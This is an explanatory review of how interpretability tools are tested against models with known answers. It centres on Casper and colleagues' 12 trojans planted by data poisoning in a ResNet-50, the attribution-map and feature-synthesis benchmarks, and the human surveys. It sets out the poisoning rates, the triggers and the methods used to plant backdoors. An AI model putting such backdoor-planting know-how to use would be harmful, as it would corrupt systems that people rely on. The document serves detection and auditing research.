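# Planted Trojans and Compiled Transformers as Tests of Interpretability Tools

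## Why interpretability tools needed models with known answers

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit adds up weighted signals from earlier units and passes on the result. Programmers choose the arrangement of the layers, but a training procedure adjusts the weights, often many millions of them, until the network gives good outputs on a large set of examples. The trained network may perform very well even though the people who trained it can't explain how it works. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain how such networks work, and it has produced many tools.

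Interpretability tools are hard to test because nobody knows what most networks have learned in training, so nobody can check whether a tool's result is right. In 2022 and 2023, several groups of researchers proposed testing the tools on networks built to contain a known answer. Some were image classifiers with a planted false rule, and others were small text-processing networks whose weights the researchers computed from a short program. The known answer about such a model is called its ground truth.

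### What the tools produce

Feature attribution methods, also called saliency methods, mark which parts of a particular input influenced the output. For an image, the result is usually a heat map. The simplest method computes, for each pixel, how much the network's score for a class would change if that pixel changed slightly. Others, including the widely used LIME and SHAP, approximate the network near the given input with a much simpler function and derive each part's importance from that function.

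Feature synthesis methods construct new inputs that produce a chosen response in a model. The user picks a unit, such as the one for the class "goldfish", and an optimiser adjusts an image step by step until it activates that unit as strongly as possible. The resulting picture is often strange, and the user has to work out what it depicts. Because the tool builds the picture from scratch, it can in principle reveal a feature that occurs nowhere in the user's data.

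A third group of tools searches for circuits. A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given task, and is naturally presented as a diagram. Much of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer reads from this list and adds its result to it. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, also called feed-forward layers. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions based on how well a "query" computed at one position matches a "key" computed at another. An MLP layer transforms the information at each position separately. A researcher might use a circuit diagram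 to claim, for instance, that a certain head copies information from the previous token and a certain MLP layer then acts on it.

### Results that nobody can mark

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, imagine a network that learns to detect cancer in X-ray images. Some of the images come from a general hospital and the rest from a cancer centre, which stamps the time in the top-left corner. Cancer is far more common in the centre's images, so the network can do well by looking for the stamp. If a heat map highlights the tissue and not the corner, the network may really be using the tissue, or it may be using the stamp and the heat map is wrong. The map looks the same in both cases. Anyone who suspected the stamp could compare the network's results on images with and without it, and would not need a heat map. But people most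 want the tool to find cues they have not thought of, and for those they have nothing to check it against.

Without known answers to check against, researchers have relied on substitutes. A popular one is to ask whether an explanation looks sensible to a person, but a person and a network can reach the same prediction in different ways. Researchers presented SmoothGrad, an attribution method from 2017, as an improvement because its heat maps were cleaner than its predecessor's, but it is not obvious that a correct heat map should be clean. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, describe a more alarming result from 2018. When researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroys whatever the network had learned, the heat maps from certain methods looked identical before and after. A heat map that traces an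 object's edges looks good whether or not those edges have anything to do with the prediction.

Another substitute is to delete the parts that the heat map ranks highest and see whether the prediction changes. Zhou and colleagues point out that this test can miss features the network uses. If a network answers yes when either of two features is present, and an input contains both, deleting one changes nothing, so that feature wrongly appears useless. Deletion also produces images unlike anything in the training data, which the network may misclassify for that reason alone. Retraining the network on the altered images avoids this problem, but the retrained network may reach the same accuracy using a different feature, in which case it doesn't show which features the original network used.

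Tools that look inside the network have the same problem. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of research that tries to explain networks by their internal mechanisms, says that it is often hard to tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one. One example is BERT, a language model from 2018. When people interpreted a pattern of activity in the model by reading the sentences that most strongly excited it, they arrived at dramatically different meanings depending on which collection of texts the sentences came from. A network also may not solve a task the way a person would. A small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face, used a method based on Fourier transforms, and researchers recognised the method only in retrospect.

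### The complaint of 2022 and 2023

Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, reviewed over 300 works, mostly on tools for studying the insides of networks. They concluded that the field was producing few tools or insights of practical use, and that engineers rarely relied on them to evaluate a system. They partly blamed how researchers tested their own work. A typical researcher would synthesise an image that activates a unit, see that it looks like a dog, and conclude that the unit detects dogs, without testing that hypothesis. Researchers also tended to show their best cases, often from toy models. Räuker and colleagues called for common benchmarks that would measure whether a tool helps an engineer, for example by leading the engineer to a flaw that the examiner already knows about.

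Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the survey, continued this criticism in a series of posts in 2023. To avoid picking easy targets, he examined every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, with "interpretability" in its title. He judged that none of the four tested its method on anything of practical value. Four papers are a small sample, and the same few people wrote much of this criticism. But their criticism also went beyond careless testing. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) observed that there were comparatively few cases of a tool finding a previously unknown bug, and offered a structural reason. Most tools analyse a network's behaviour on a particular dataset, so they can reveal only how it responds to features the user has already collected, while many failures in deployment come from features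 missing from that dataset.

Not everyone agrees that interpretability work should be judged by its usefulness. In other sciences, work on toy problems has often led to theories that later solved practical problems, and a thorough understanding of small mechanisms may prove useful in ways that are hard to predict. Räuker and colleagues themselves wanted exploratory work to continue, and Sharkey and colleagues recommend pursuing scientific and engineering results in parallel.

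This disagreement matters less for testing than it might seem, because someone who only wants to understand a network has as much reason as an engineer to check whether the tool works.

### Early attempts to plant the answer

Yang and Kim cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, using the same pictures for both. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell to chance, while the scene network's did not fall. The object's pixels therefore mattered more to the object network, and a sound attribution method should give them more weight there. This ground truth is only relative, since it doesn't establish how much weight the pixels should get in either network.

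Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted a bug by putting every bird in their training set on a sky background and every dog in front of bamboo. The resulting network could sort empty backgrounds into "bird" and "dog" with 97 percent accuracy. The heat maps highlighted the background, but it is less clear whether this helps people spot the bug. In an accompanying study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They looked at the heat maps and rated on a five-point scale whether the company should sell each model. The median rating was 2 or 3 for a model with a planted background cue, depending on the attribution method, and 3 or 4 for a sound model. Some participants still recommended the faulty model. Across all the bugs tested, participants relied mainly on the model's predictions rather than the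 heat maps.

Zhou and colleagues then disputed the ground truth, because planting a cue does not guarantee that the network depends on it. They trained a network on the bird-and-dog pictures and found that it did well on the backgrounds alone and also on the animals alone. A heat map that marked the animal might therefore be correct, but the test would count it as a mistake.

They solve this by making the original image content less reliable for predicting the label. In a task with two classes, they keep each image's label with probability *r* and flip it otherwise. A network that uses only the original content then has an expected accuracy of at most max(*r*, 1 − *r*). Next they add a mark, such as a watermark, to the images with one of the new labels. If a network's expected accuracy exceeds the bound, it must be using the mark. At *r* = 0.5, the original content doesn't help predict the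 label, so a near-perfect network has to rely almost entirely on the region where the mark may appear. Close to 100 percent of the heat map's total weight should therefore fall inside that region.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks in this way to tell apart similar species of bird, with marks that included blurring, noise and watermarks. About 70 percent of the networks passed 95 percent accuracy. On these, none of the five attribution methods they tested came consistently near the required figure. SHAP did best, averaging 69 percent when the region covered 40 percent of the image, where a random heat map would have scored 40 percent. This was the most carefully constructed of the early tests, so its poor results are harder to blame on the test itself.

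*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) also lists a "ground-truth problem" among the obstacles to testing explanations, and describes how artificial decision rules, or decoys, can put a bug into a model on purpose. But someone who plants a false cue and then checks whether the heat map marks it already knows where to look. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) raises this objection to the experiments of Adebayo and colleagues, arguing that it is harder to identify the false cue in the first place.

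In 2021, Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed an auditing game for language models. An attacker secretly alters a model so that it violates a stated specification. An auditor, who isn't told what was changed, must then describe what is wrong with the model. The auditor can inspect the altered model's internals but can't see its training data or the original version. A judge who knows the alteration scores the description. Researchers at OpenAI had already used a game of this kind to gauge their progress; one example was an image classifier altered to label pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Hubinger also wanted to train a language model to act as the auditor. Räuker and colleagues took up the game as a tractable form for the benchmarks they were calling for.

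### Behavioural and mechanistic ground truth

Casper and colleagues built such a benchmark by planting 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan, or backdoor, is a planted rule that makes a network give a chosen wrong output when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Experimenters usually plant trojans by data poisoning, in which they alter a small share of the training examples so that the network learns the rule during training. One of the 12 makes the classifier label any image that contains a fork as a cicada. To plant it, Casper and colleagues took ordinary photographs that happened to include a fork, changed their labels to "cicada", and trained an existing network a little further on the altered data.

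The experimenters now have behavioural ground truth, meaning they know which input causes which output. They can use it to evaluate some tools. If a feature synthesis method produces pictures for the class "cicada" and people recognise a fork in them, the method has found the planted rule. But behavioural ground truth is not enough to evaluate a circuit diagram, because training determined how the network implements the rule, as it does in any other network. Nobody knows which units respond to the fork, which layers they are in, or how their signal overrides the evidence for a plate of pasta. Nobody even knows whether the network recognises forks or only a row of shiny parallel lines.

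The experimenters know exactly which rule they tried to plant, but it is a little uncertain which rule the network learned. On new images that contain a fork, the trojan works only 30.8 percent of the time. The network may have learned a narrower rule, and a tool that described that rule correctly could appear to have failed.

Mechanistic ground truth is knowledge of which internal components carry out which step of a model's computation. Ordinary training does not provide it, so researchers have obtained it by computing the weights directly. They write a short program in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, and a compiler such as Tracr turns the program into the weights of a compiled transformer. If the program counts how often each token occurs and then compares the counts, the researchers know which components do the counting, which do the comparing,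 and where in the residual stream the counts travel between them. They can then check a tool's circuit diagram for components that are correct, missing or wrongly included.

Mechanistic ground truth includes behavioural ground truth, since anyone with the program can work out the output for any input. Knowing the behaviour is not enough to identify the mechanism, because many different arrangements of units could make a classifier confuse forks with cicadas. A compiled transformer provides mechanistic ground truth, but it can do only what a person was able to write as a program, and its weights have never been trained. A trojan provides only the behavioural kind, but it can be planted in a classifier of ordinary size that learned everything else from real photographs.

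## Trojans planted in an image classifier, and the test of attribution maps

Casper and colleagues built their benchmark on a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier already trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled pictures. To plant 12 trojans, four of each of three types, they altered a small share of the pictures and trained the network for two more passes through the collection. They drew each trojan's wrong label at random from the 1,000 classes, so nobody could guess the pairings from general knowledge.

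### Three types of trigger

A patch trojan responds to a small picture pasted onto a photograph, such as a smiley emoji. Casper and colleagues poisoned 1 in every 3,000 training images this way, a few hundred in total. Each photograph measured 224 by 224 pixels and each patch 64 by 64, so the patch covered about 8 percent of the image. They placed each patch at random, varied its colours, added noise and blurred its edges. Without the blurring, the network might have learned to respond to any sharp-edged square.

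A style trojan responds to the look of the whole image. Style transfer redraws a photograph in the texture of another picture, such as one of jellybeans or elephant skin. The poisoning rate was again 1 in 3,000.

The four natural-feature trojans respond to a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a donut. None of these objects has its own ImageNet class. The experimenters used an existing detector to find suitable photographs, then relabelled about 1 in 1,500 images for each trojan without changing any pixels.

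| Trigger | Type | Images it works on | Planted label | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Any | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Patch | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | Style | Any | Vizsla (a dog breed) | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Any | Ice cream | 100% |
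| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | Style | Ladles | Capuchin | 82.0% |
| Fork | Natural feature | Any | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Natural feature | Any | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Natural feature | Any | Cellphone | 37.2% |
| Donut | Natural feature | Any | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

The success rate is the share of new images containing the trigger to which the network gives the planted label. It is much lower for natural features, probably because a pasted emoji looks nearly the same every time, while real forks vary in size and angle and may be half hidden under food. Casper and colleagues still think these four may be the most realistic of the set. The network learned to associate forks with cicadas in much the same way that any network trained on ImageNet learns to associate them with food.

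Eight of the trojans are universal, meaning the trigger works on any image. The other four are class-universal, meaning the trigger works on any image of one particular class. For example, a green star makes the network classify a wallet as an orangutan but should not change how it classifies a teapot. To teach the network this restriction, the experimenters paired every poisoned wallet image with an image of something else that also carried the star but kept its correct label. They included these trojans because some real failures come from an unusual combination of features rather than a single one.

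The planting had a cost. On ordinary images without triggers, the network's accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points.

Every trigger is something a person can see and name, which is unusual in research on trojans. Security researchers treat trojans as attacks and worry most about triggers too faint for people to notice. Casper and colleagues wanted to evaluate tools that help people oversee a network. If the trigger were an invisible pattern of pixel changes, even a perfect tool could only show people something they would not recognise. They therefore chose objects and textures that most people would know.

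### Sixteen methods against an edge detector

They first tested feature attribution methods, using only the patch trojans. They planted the same trojans in a second network, the 19-layer VGG-19, and pasted triggers onto 100 photographs. Then they ran 16 methods from Captum, a public library of attribution tools, on each network.

Ten of the methods rely on gradients, which give the score's sensitivity to each pixel. The other six hide or replace parts of the image and measure how the score changes. Occlusion, the simplest of these six, slides a blank square across the image and measures how far the score falls at each position.

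Casper and colleagues graded each heat map by its pixel-wise correlation with the true location of the trigger. They recorded that location as a mask, a grid with 1 for every pixel inside the patch and 0 for every pixel outside it. If *a* is the heat map's value at a pixel and *m* is the mask's value there, the correlation over all pixels is

Σ(*a* − mean *a*)(*m* − mean *m*) / √[Σ(*a* − mean *a*)² × Σ(*m* − mean *m*)²].

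In an image of 4 by 4 pixels, the trigger might fill the four pixels in the bottom-right corner. If a heat map gives a value of 1 to three of those pixels and to one pixel elsewhere, and 0 to the rest, both grids have a mean of ¼. Each of the three hits adds ¾ × ¾ = 9/16 to the numerator of the correlation. The missed trigger pixel and the false alarm each subtract 3/16, and the eleven pixels that are 0 in both grids add 1/16 each. The total is 2. Each grid's sum of squares is 3, so the correlation is 2/√(3 × 3), or about 0.67. Other heat maps for the same image would score as follows.

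| Heat map | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 on exactly the four trigger pixels | 1.00 |
| 1 on the whole right half, including the trigger | 0.58 |
| 1 on one trigger pixel and three others | 0.00 |
| 1 on two trigger pixels and −1 on the other two | 0.00 |

For comparison, they scored an edge detector, a simple filter that marks places where an image changes sharply. It doesn't use the network, so it has no information about which parts of the picture affect the prediction. It can still score above zero if the patch contains more edges than its surroundings. An attribution method uses the network, so it should score considerably higher.

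Most of the 16 methods did not beat the edge detector, and only occlusion did so consistently. Five others beat it on average, by modest margins: the plain gradient (called "Saliency" in Captum), feature ablation, feature permutation, LIME and Shapley value sampling. Five of the six methods that alter the image came out ahead on average, but the plain gradient was the only one of the ten gradient methods to do so. A likely reason is that covering the patch removes the whole cause of the wrong label at once, whereas no single pixel of an emoji matters much on its own.

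Casper and colleagues saw "few signs of success" in these scores. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Jacob Steinhardt, who had run a related test in 2022, read them slightly more favorably, saying that most methods could roughly locate the trigger but failed to beat a simple baseline. Both descriptions fit the results. For someone who has to use the heat maps, the failure to beat the baseline matters more, because a map no better than an outline drawing adds little to looking at the picture. In *EIS IV*, one of his 2023 posts, Casper took the comparison as a sign that these methods may struggle to show people anything new. On their project page, Casper and colleagues are more cautious. They grant that a method may be useful despite a low score, but note that an edge detector is not hard to beat.

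### How fair the test was

The test was much easier than real debugging in one respect, because the methods received images that already contained the trigger, which an engineer looking for an unknown bug would not have. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* (2023), which invited other researchers to try the benchmark, describes trojans as a basic sanity check and acknowledges that not all real bugs will resemble them. Poor results on such an easy version of the task are therefore more informative than good results would have been.

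The test also left out eight of the 12 trojans. A style trigger changes the whole picture, so a heat map has no particular location to mark. Forks and apples do have locations, but to test them the experimenters would have needed an outline of the object in every photograph.

In other respects the scoring may have been too harsh. Two of the four patch trojans are class-universal. In one of them, the network answers "orangutan" only if it recognises both the wallet and the star. A correct heat map might well mark both, but the mask covers only the star. A map that marks only the emoji's eyes would also lose points, even if the network relies only on the eyes.

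The sign of the values matters too. Attribution methods often give positive values to pixels that raise a score and negative values to pixels that lower it. The heat maps in this test ranged from −1 to 1, which suggests that the experimenters kept the signs. If so, a method could concentrate all its weight on the patch and still score zero on the test, as in the last row of the table above. This would put gradient methods at a particular disadvantage, because their values often change sign from one pixel to the next.

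An earlier experiment avoided some of these problems. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, planted trojans in 36 image classifiers, using coloured and textured shapes as triggers, and tested seven attribution methods on them. They drew a box around the region each method ranked highest and measured its overlap with the true trigger. They also replaced the pixels inside the box with the same pixels from the original, unpoisoned photograph and checked whether the network returned to the correct label. A method scores well on this second measure if it finds whatever part of the trigger the network needs. Six of the seven methods failed to highlight the whole trigger, which broadly agrees with the 2023 result.

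The two experiments differ on occlusion, however. Casper and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier debugging test that had included it, but Lin and colleagues had tested it, with erratic results. On a VGG-16 network with a trigger of 60 by 60 pixels in the corner, occlusion had the best overlap of the seven methods, at 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the trigger appeared at random positions, occlusion had the worst overlap, at 0.10, and replacing the pixels it picked out restored the correct label only 9 percent of the time. The trigger was almost the same size as the patches in the 2023 test, so occlusion's lead in that test may depend on details such as the size of the sliding square. Casper and colleagues also warn that occlusion is known to work poorly on small features, large features and sets of features.

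### Comparing a faulty network with normal ones

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, used an approach that needs no mask. They trained 12 normal ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random starting point, and collected 24 anomalous ones. Some anomalies were stark, such as training on very noisy images, and usually lowered the network's ordinary accuracy. Others were subtle: a backdoor, a class number printed in the corner of some training images, blurred faces, or the removal of every picture of one class, such as backpacks.

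They then measured how unusual each anomalous network's heat maps looked. For a given image, they divided the average visual distance between that network's map and the 12 normal networks' maps by the average distance among the normal maps. A score well above 1 means the map stands out. A method "detected" an anomalous network if the network's average score over 50 ordinary images was higher than that of every normal network.

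They tested four attribution methods and one feature synthesis method, Caricatures, which draws an image of what a given layer responds to in a photograph. All five detected nearly all the stark anomalies, but none detected the network trained on blurred faces or any of the three with a missing class. Results on the other subtle anomalies varied by method. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, detected all four networks trained with printed class numbers but only one of the six with backdoors. Caricatures detected all six backdoors but only one of the four networks trained with printed numbers.

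Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the scores could separate images that set off the anomaly from images that did not. For backdoors, with each of the four attribution methods, an image with the trigger scored higher than one without it at least 94 percent of the time. This result is compatible with the 2023 one because the two tests measure different things. Casper and colleagues checked whether a heat map marks the right pixels, while Denain and Steinhardt checked only whether it differs from a normal network's map, and a map can differ while marking the wrong place. Denain and Steinhardt also always used the maps to explain the class that a network had chosen. On a triggered image, the backdoored network chooses the planted label and the normal ones usually choose the true label, so the maps explain different classes and would probably differ anyway.

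Unlike a mask, Denain and Steinhardt's approach can cover faults that have no location in the image, such as a missing class. But it requires a set of normal networks for comparison, which the developer of a large new model rarely has. They designed their tests to be easy. For half of their backdoors, they poisoned 30 to 50 percent of the training set, compared with 1 image in 3,000 for the patches of 2023. They concluded that passing such a test shows little, but failing it is strong evidence that a method is not sensitive enough.

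### Later results

The 16 scores date from 2023. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) tested nine methods on three image collections, including ImageNet. They refined Lin and colleagues' replacement test by swapping a heat map's highest-ranked pixels for the originals, a few percent at a time, and tracking how quickly the trojan stopped working. Methods based on gradients, or on gradients added up along a path, generally beat those that produce a coarse map from the network's last layers.

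Yang and colleagues also found that the set-up could change the results considerably. The three plain gradient methods did better on all three collections when the experimenters ignored the signs of the values, which supports the suspicion that signed scoring lowered the results of some gradient methods in 2023. The study doesn't settle whether methods that alter the image work better than those that use gradients, because it left out occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which the researchers considered unreliable and computationally demanding. The heat maps located the trigger no better when it was more visible, so the conspicuous patches of 2023 probably didn't give the methods an advantage.

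Attribution maps can also be useful without people reading them. TrojAI, a US government research programme on detecting trojans, used them to distinguish trojaned networks from clean ones. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the maps of trojaned networks often show abnormal patterns of importance around the trigger. Researchers compute maps for many networks of both kinds, train a classifier on the maps to tell the two kinds apart, and test it on networks it has not seen. Individual maps don't have to mark the trigger accurately, as long as the two groups of maps differ overall. But the method requires enough networks already known to be trojaned or clean.

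## Feature-synthesis tools and the human trials

In the test of attribution maps, every tool received photographs that already contained the trigger. Feature synthesis methods receive much less information. For the fork trojan, a method gets the network and the label "cicada", but no hint about forks. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods this way and added two of their own.

### How the tools build an image

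All of these methods adjust an image step by step to raise the network's score for the chosen class. Without some restriction, the result usually looks like coloured static, because networks respond to many fine patterns that mean nothing to people, and adding these patterns is often the quickest way to raise the score. Researchers call them adversarial noise. The methods differ mainly in how they stop the optimiser from producing it.

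TABOR, a method from 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger itself. It assumes that a trigger is a pattern *p* that covers part of a photograph *x*. A mask *m* gives each pixel a value between 0 (keep the photograph) and 1 (show the pattern), so the altered image is

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · *p*.

The optimiser adjusts *m* and *p* until the network gives the altered images the chosen label. Penalty terms favour small, simple patterns, because a large enough change could produce any label. The TABOR paper reports recovering triggers of a few pixels but having difficulty with larger ones. Casper and colleagues reproduced the results on small triggers before adjusting the settings for their own trojans. For the style trojans, which change the whole picture, they used a uniform mask and relaxed the penalties.

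Feature visualisation draws a whole image for one chosen neuron, without using a photograph. Casper and colleagues applied it to the output neuron for the planted label and to ten neurons in the second-to-last layer. To choose those ten, they ran ordinary images through the network, doubled the activation of each neuron in that layer one at a time, and picked the neurons whose doubling raised the planted label's score the most on average.

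They drew both kinds of neuron in two ways. In the Fourier form, the optimiser adjusts the strengths of the waves that add up to an image, rather than adjusting the pixels directly. In the CPPN (compositional pattern-producing network) form, it adjusts the weights of a second, small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Neighbouring pixels then tend to get similar colours, so the picture consists of fairly smooth shapes.

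An adversarial patch is a small square that, when pasted onto a photograph, makes the network give the chosen label. The optimiser starts from a random square and tests it on different photographs, in random places and under random distortions, so that the patch can't depend on one background. A penalty also discourages sharp differences between neighbouring pixels.

Robust feature-level adversaries are also patches, but they come from an image generator, a network that has learned to turn a list of numbers into a realistic picture. The optimiser changes the generator's internal activations instead of changing the pixels directly, so the patch tends to look like an object rather than static.

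*Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* describes these differences in terms of priors, meaning assumptions about what a trigger looks like. TABOR has a weak prior and the image generator has a strong one. A strong prior helps when the trigger is a recognisable object, as all 12 were meant to be. But in an interview with the AI safety podcaster Daniel Filan, Casper said that a strong prior also makes a method worse at finding unusual features. A generator trained on a set of pictures might be little better at revealing strange triggers than the pictures themselves.

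A weak prior can cause methods that reconstruct triggers to report a trojan where there is none. According to *DISTIL Data Free Inversion of Suspicious Trojan Inputs via Latent Diffusion* (Mirzaei, 2025), these methods often return adversarial noise instead of the true trigger. Clean networks respond to such noise too.

### The two new methods

The original feature-level method produces one patch per run. For the first of their own methods, Casper and colleagues retrained the generator until its pictures fooled the classifier. The retrained generator can produce any number of different patches, so it is quick to draw a large sample and keep the best.

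The second is SNAFUE, short for "search for natural adversarial features using embeddings". People often find synthetic images hard to describe, and even when a patch looks like a fork, the network may be responding to some faint pattern inside it. SNAFUE therefore uses synthetic patches only to help find real photographs. For the cicada trojan, it would work as follows.

1. Use the image generator to make ten synthetic patches that cause the network to answer "cicada".
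2. Feed these ten patches and 265,457 natural images to the network under study, and record the activations of its second-to-last layer for each. This list of numbers is the image's embedding. Two images with similar embeddings look alike to the network, whether or not they look alike to people.
3. Compare the embeddings and keep the 300 natural images closest to any of the synthetic patches. Leave out any image for which the network already ranks "cicada" among its ten likeliest labels, because the search would otherwise return pictures of cicadas.
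4. Paste each of the 300 into 50 photographs at random positions, and keep the ten that raise the network's confidence in "cicada" the most.

The comparison in the third step uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Casper and colleagues first reduce the influence of activations on which the ten synthetic patches disagree, reasoning that whatever makes the network classify an image as a cicada should be present in all the successful patches. If an activation has mean *μ* and standard deviation *s* across the patches, they multiply it by 1 − *s*/*μ*, or by 0 if *s* is larger than *μ*. An activation with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 is multiplied by 0.75, while one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 3 is multiplied by 0. They also give more weight to the patches that fooled the network most.

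The natural images need to be embedded only once per network, so most of the computing time goes into the synthetic patches. The method returns ten ordinary photographs, which a person can usually describe at a glance. Casper and colleagues also used it to find flaws that nobody had planted.

SNAFUE can't find a feature that is missing from its collection of natural images, and it may miss one that is there. When Casper and colleagues added the four true patch triggers to the collection, the correct trigger appeared among the final ten images for only two of the four trojans. In other searches, the filter failed to remove pictures of close variants of the target class. For example, a search for images that would get a hippopotamus classified as an Indian elephant returned African elephants.

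### A thousand people and eight options

Each method produced 100 images for each trojan, and Casper and colleagues kept the ten that best met the optimiser's goal. They then ran ten surveys, one for each of the nine methods and one that showed the images from all nine together. A different group of 100 people took each survey, for a total of 1,000. They were English-speaking adults who do paid tasks online, and nobody told them how the tools worked.

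A survey had 12 questions, one per trojan, plus an easy one to catch people who weren't paying attention. Each question showed the images and asked which of eight options they resembled. The options were pictures for patch and style trojans and words for natural-feature trojans. The seven wrong options were similar to the trigger in colour or meaning. For a fork, for example, they included other kitchen items. Random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time.

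The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for each type of trojan.

| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Inner neurons, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Output neuron, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Inner neurons, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Output neuron, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
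| Feature-level, original | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Feature-level, retrained generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The original feature-level method was the best single method, at 47 percent. The often-quoted 49 percent comes from the survey that combined all nine methods. Neither Fourier method did better than guessing.

Results varied widely from one trojan to the next, which the averages don't show. With the original feature-level method, 98 percent of people recognised the fork, compared with only 1 percent with the closely related retrained generator. For the strawberry patch, the retrained generator did better, with 69 percent against 10 percent for the original. When shown the CPPN picture of the output neuron, 97 percent of people identified the smiley emoji but only 1 percent identified the strawberry.

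For every patch and natural-feature trojan, at least one method enabled 69 percent or more of the respondents to pick the trigger, but nobody could have predicted which method it would be. Casper and colleagues concluded that engineers should use several tools together rather than look for a single best one. Their combined survey gives this advice only modest support. It had the highest average, but it did not beat the best individual method on any trojan. For example, people who saw one method's clear picture of a donut next to eight sets of less helpful images did worse than people who saw the clear picture alone.

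Images of inner neurons did worse than images of the output neuron in the CPPN form (24 versus 37 percent), and the two did equally badly in the Fourier form. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network recognises a trigger through a pattern of activity across many neurons, so no single neuron represents it, and that most of the ten inner neurons had little to do with the trigger. This explanation is sensible, but a software problem may also have contributed. The standard code for drawing inner neurons sometimes returned a plain grey square, and some of these squares went into the surveys.

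No method worked on the style trojans. Most scores in that column are close to 12.5 percent, and the combined survey scored below that. One likely reason is that several methods can only produce a small patch, while these trojans respond to a change in the texture of the whole image.

### What 49 percent means

If a share *q* of a large population would answer a question correctly, the share in a sample of 100 people has a standard error of √(*q*(1 − *q*)/100). This is largest when *q* is one half, where it equals 5 percentage points, and the standard error of an average over 12 questions can't be larger than that. The combined survey's 49 percent is therefore at least seven standard errors above guessing, so people clearly got some information from the images. Its 2-point lead over the best single method could be due to chance, because both surveys have some error and the difference between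 them could have a standard error of up to 7 points.

Some of the 49 percent comes from lucky guesses. If a share *k* of people recognised the trigger and the rest chose at random, the expected score would be *k* + (1 − *k*)/8, so a score of 49 percent implies that *k* is about 42 percent. This estimate is rough because people who don't recognise the trigger choose whatever the images most resemble, which can push the score up or down.

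TABOR's images for the style trojans were essentially random noise, yet people chose correctly 27 percent of the time, and 45 percent of the time for jellybeans. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise merely looked more like the right texture than like the other answer choices. TABOR therefore probably got the best style scores in the table without finding any of the style trojans.

Respondents chose "bowl" for the retrained generator's attempt at a fork, which Casper described to Filan as something like a pile of spaghetti in front of grey stripes. Casper thought he would have answered "fork" himself, because he knows that networks often react strongly to stripes and would have taken them for the tines. He thinks the survey results are probably a lower bound on how much the tools can help a trained user. There is little data on this, but when he informally showed some of the images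 to colleagues, they typically got about two out of four right.

A trained auditor would do better with the same images, but would not have the survey's list of eight options, which was certain to include the answer. Casper and colleagues also helped the tools by telling each method which label to aim for, while a real auditor would have 1,000 labels to consider and no reason to suspect "cicada". For the trojans that work on only one class of image, they gave most of the methods background photographs of the right class, such as wallets for the green star.

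The score also depends on the mix of trojans. The combined survey would have averaged about 70 percent without the four style trojans and 8 percent with only style trojans. People usually recognised the everyday objects, recognised the pasted pictures a little more than half the time, and hardly ever recognised a texture, so an overall success rate of about half is a poor summary of the trial.

Casper and colleagues also concluded that synthesis methods "do more with less" than attribution methods, since they don't need images that contain the trigger. Synthesis methods do need less, but the experiments did not directly compare the two families' results. They scored attribution maps by correlation and tested synthesised images by asking people questions about them, and these two measures can't be converted into each other.

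### An automated judge

Surveys of this size are expensive, so Casper and colleagues also gave the questions to CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches another image or a piece of text. CLIP embedded each synthesised image and each of the eight options, compared the embeddings, and converted the similarities into confidences that add up to 1. Its score was its confidence in the correct option, usually averaged over the ten images.

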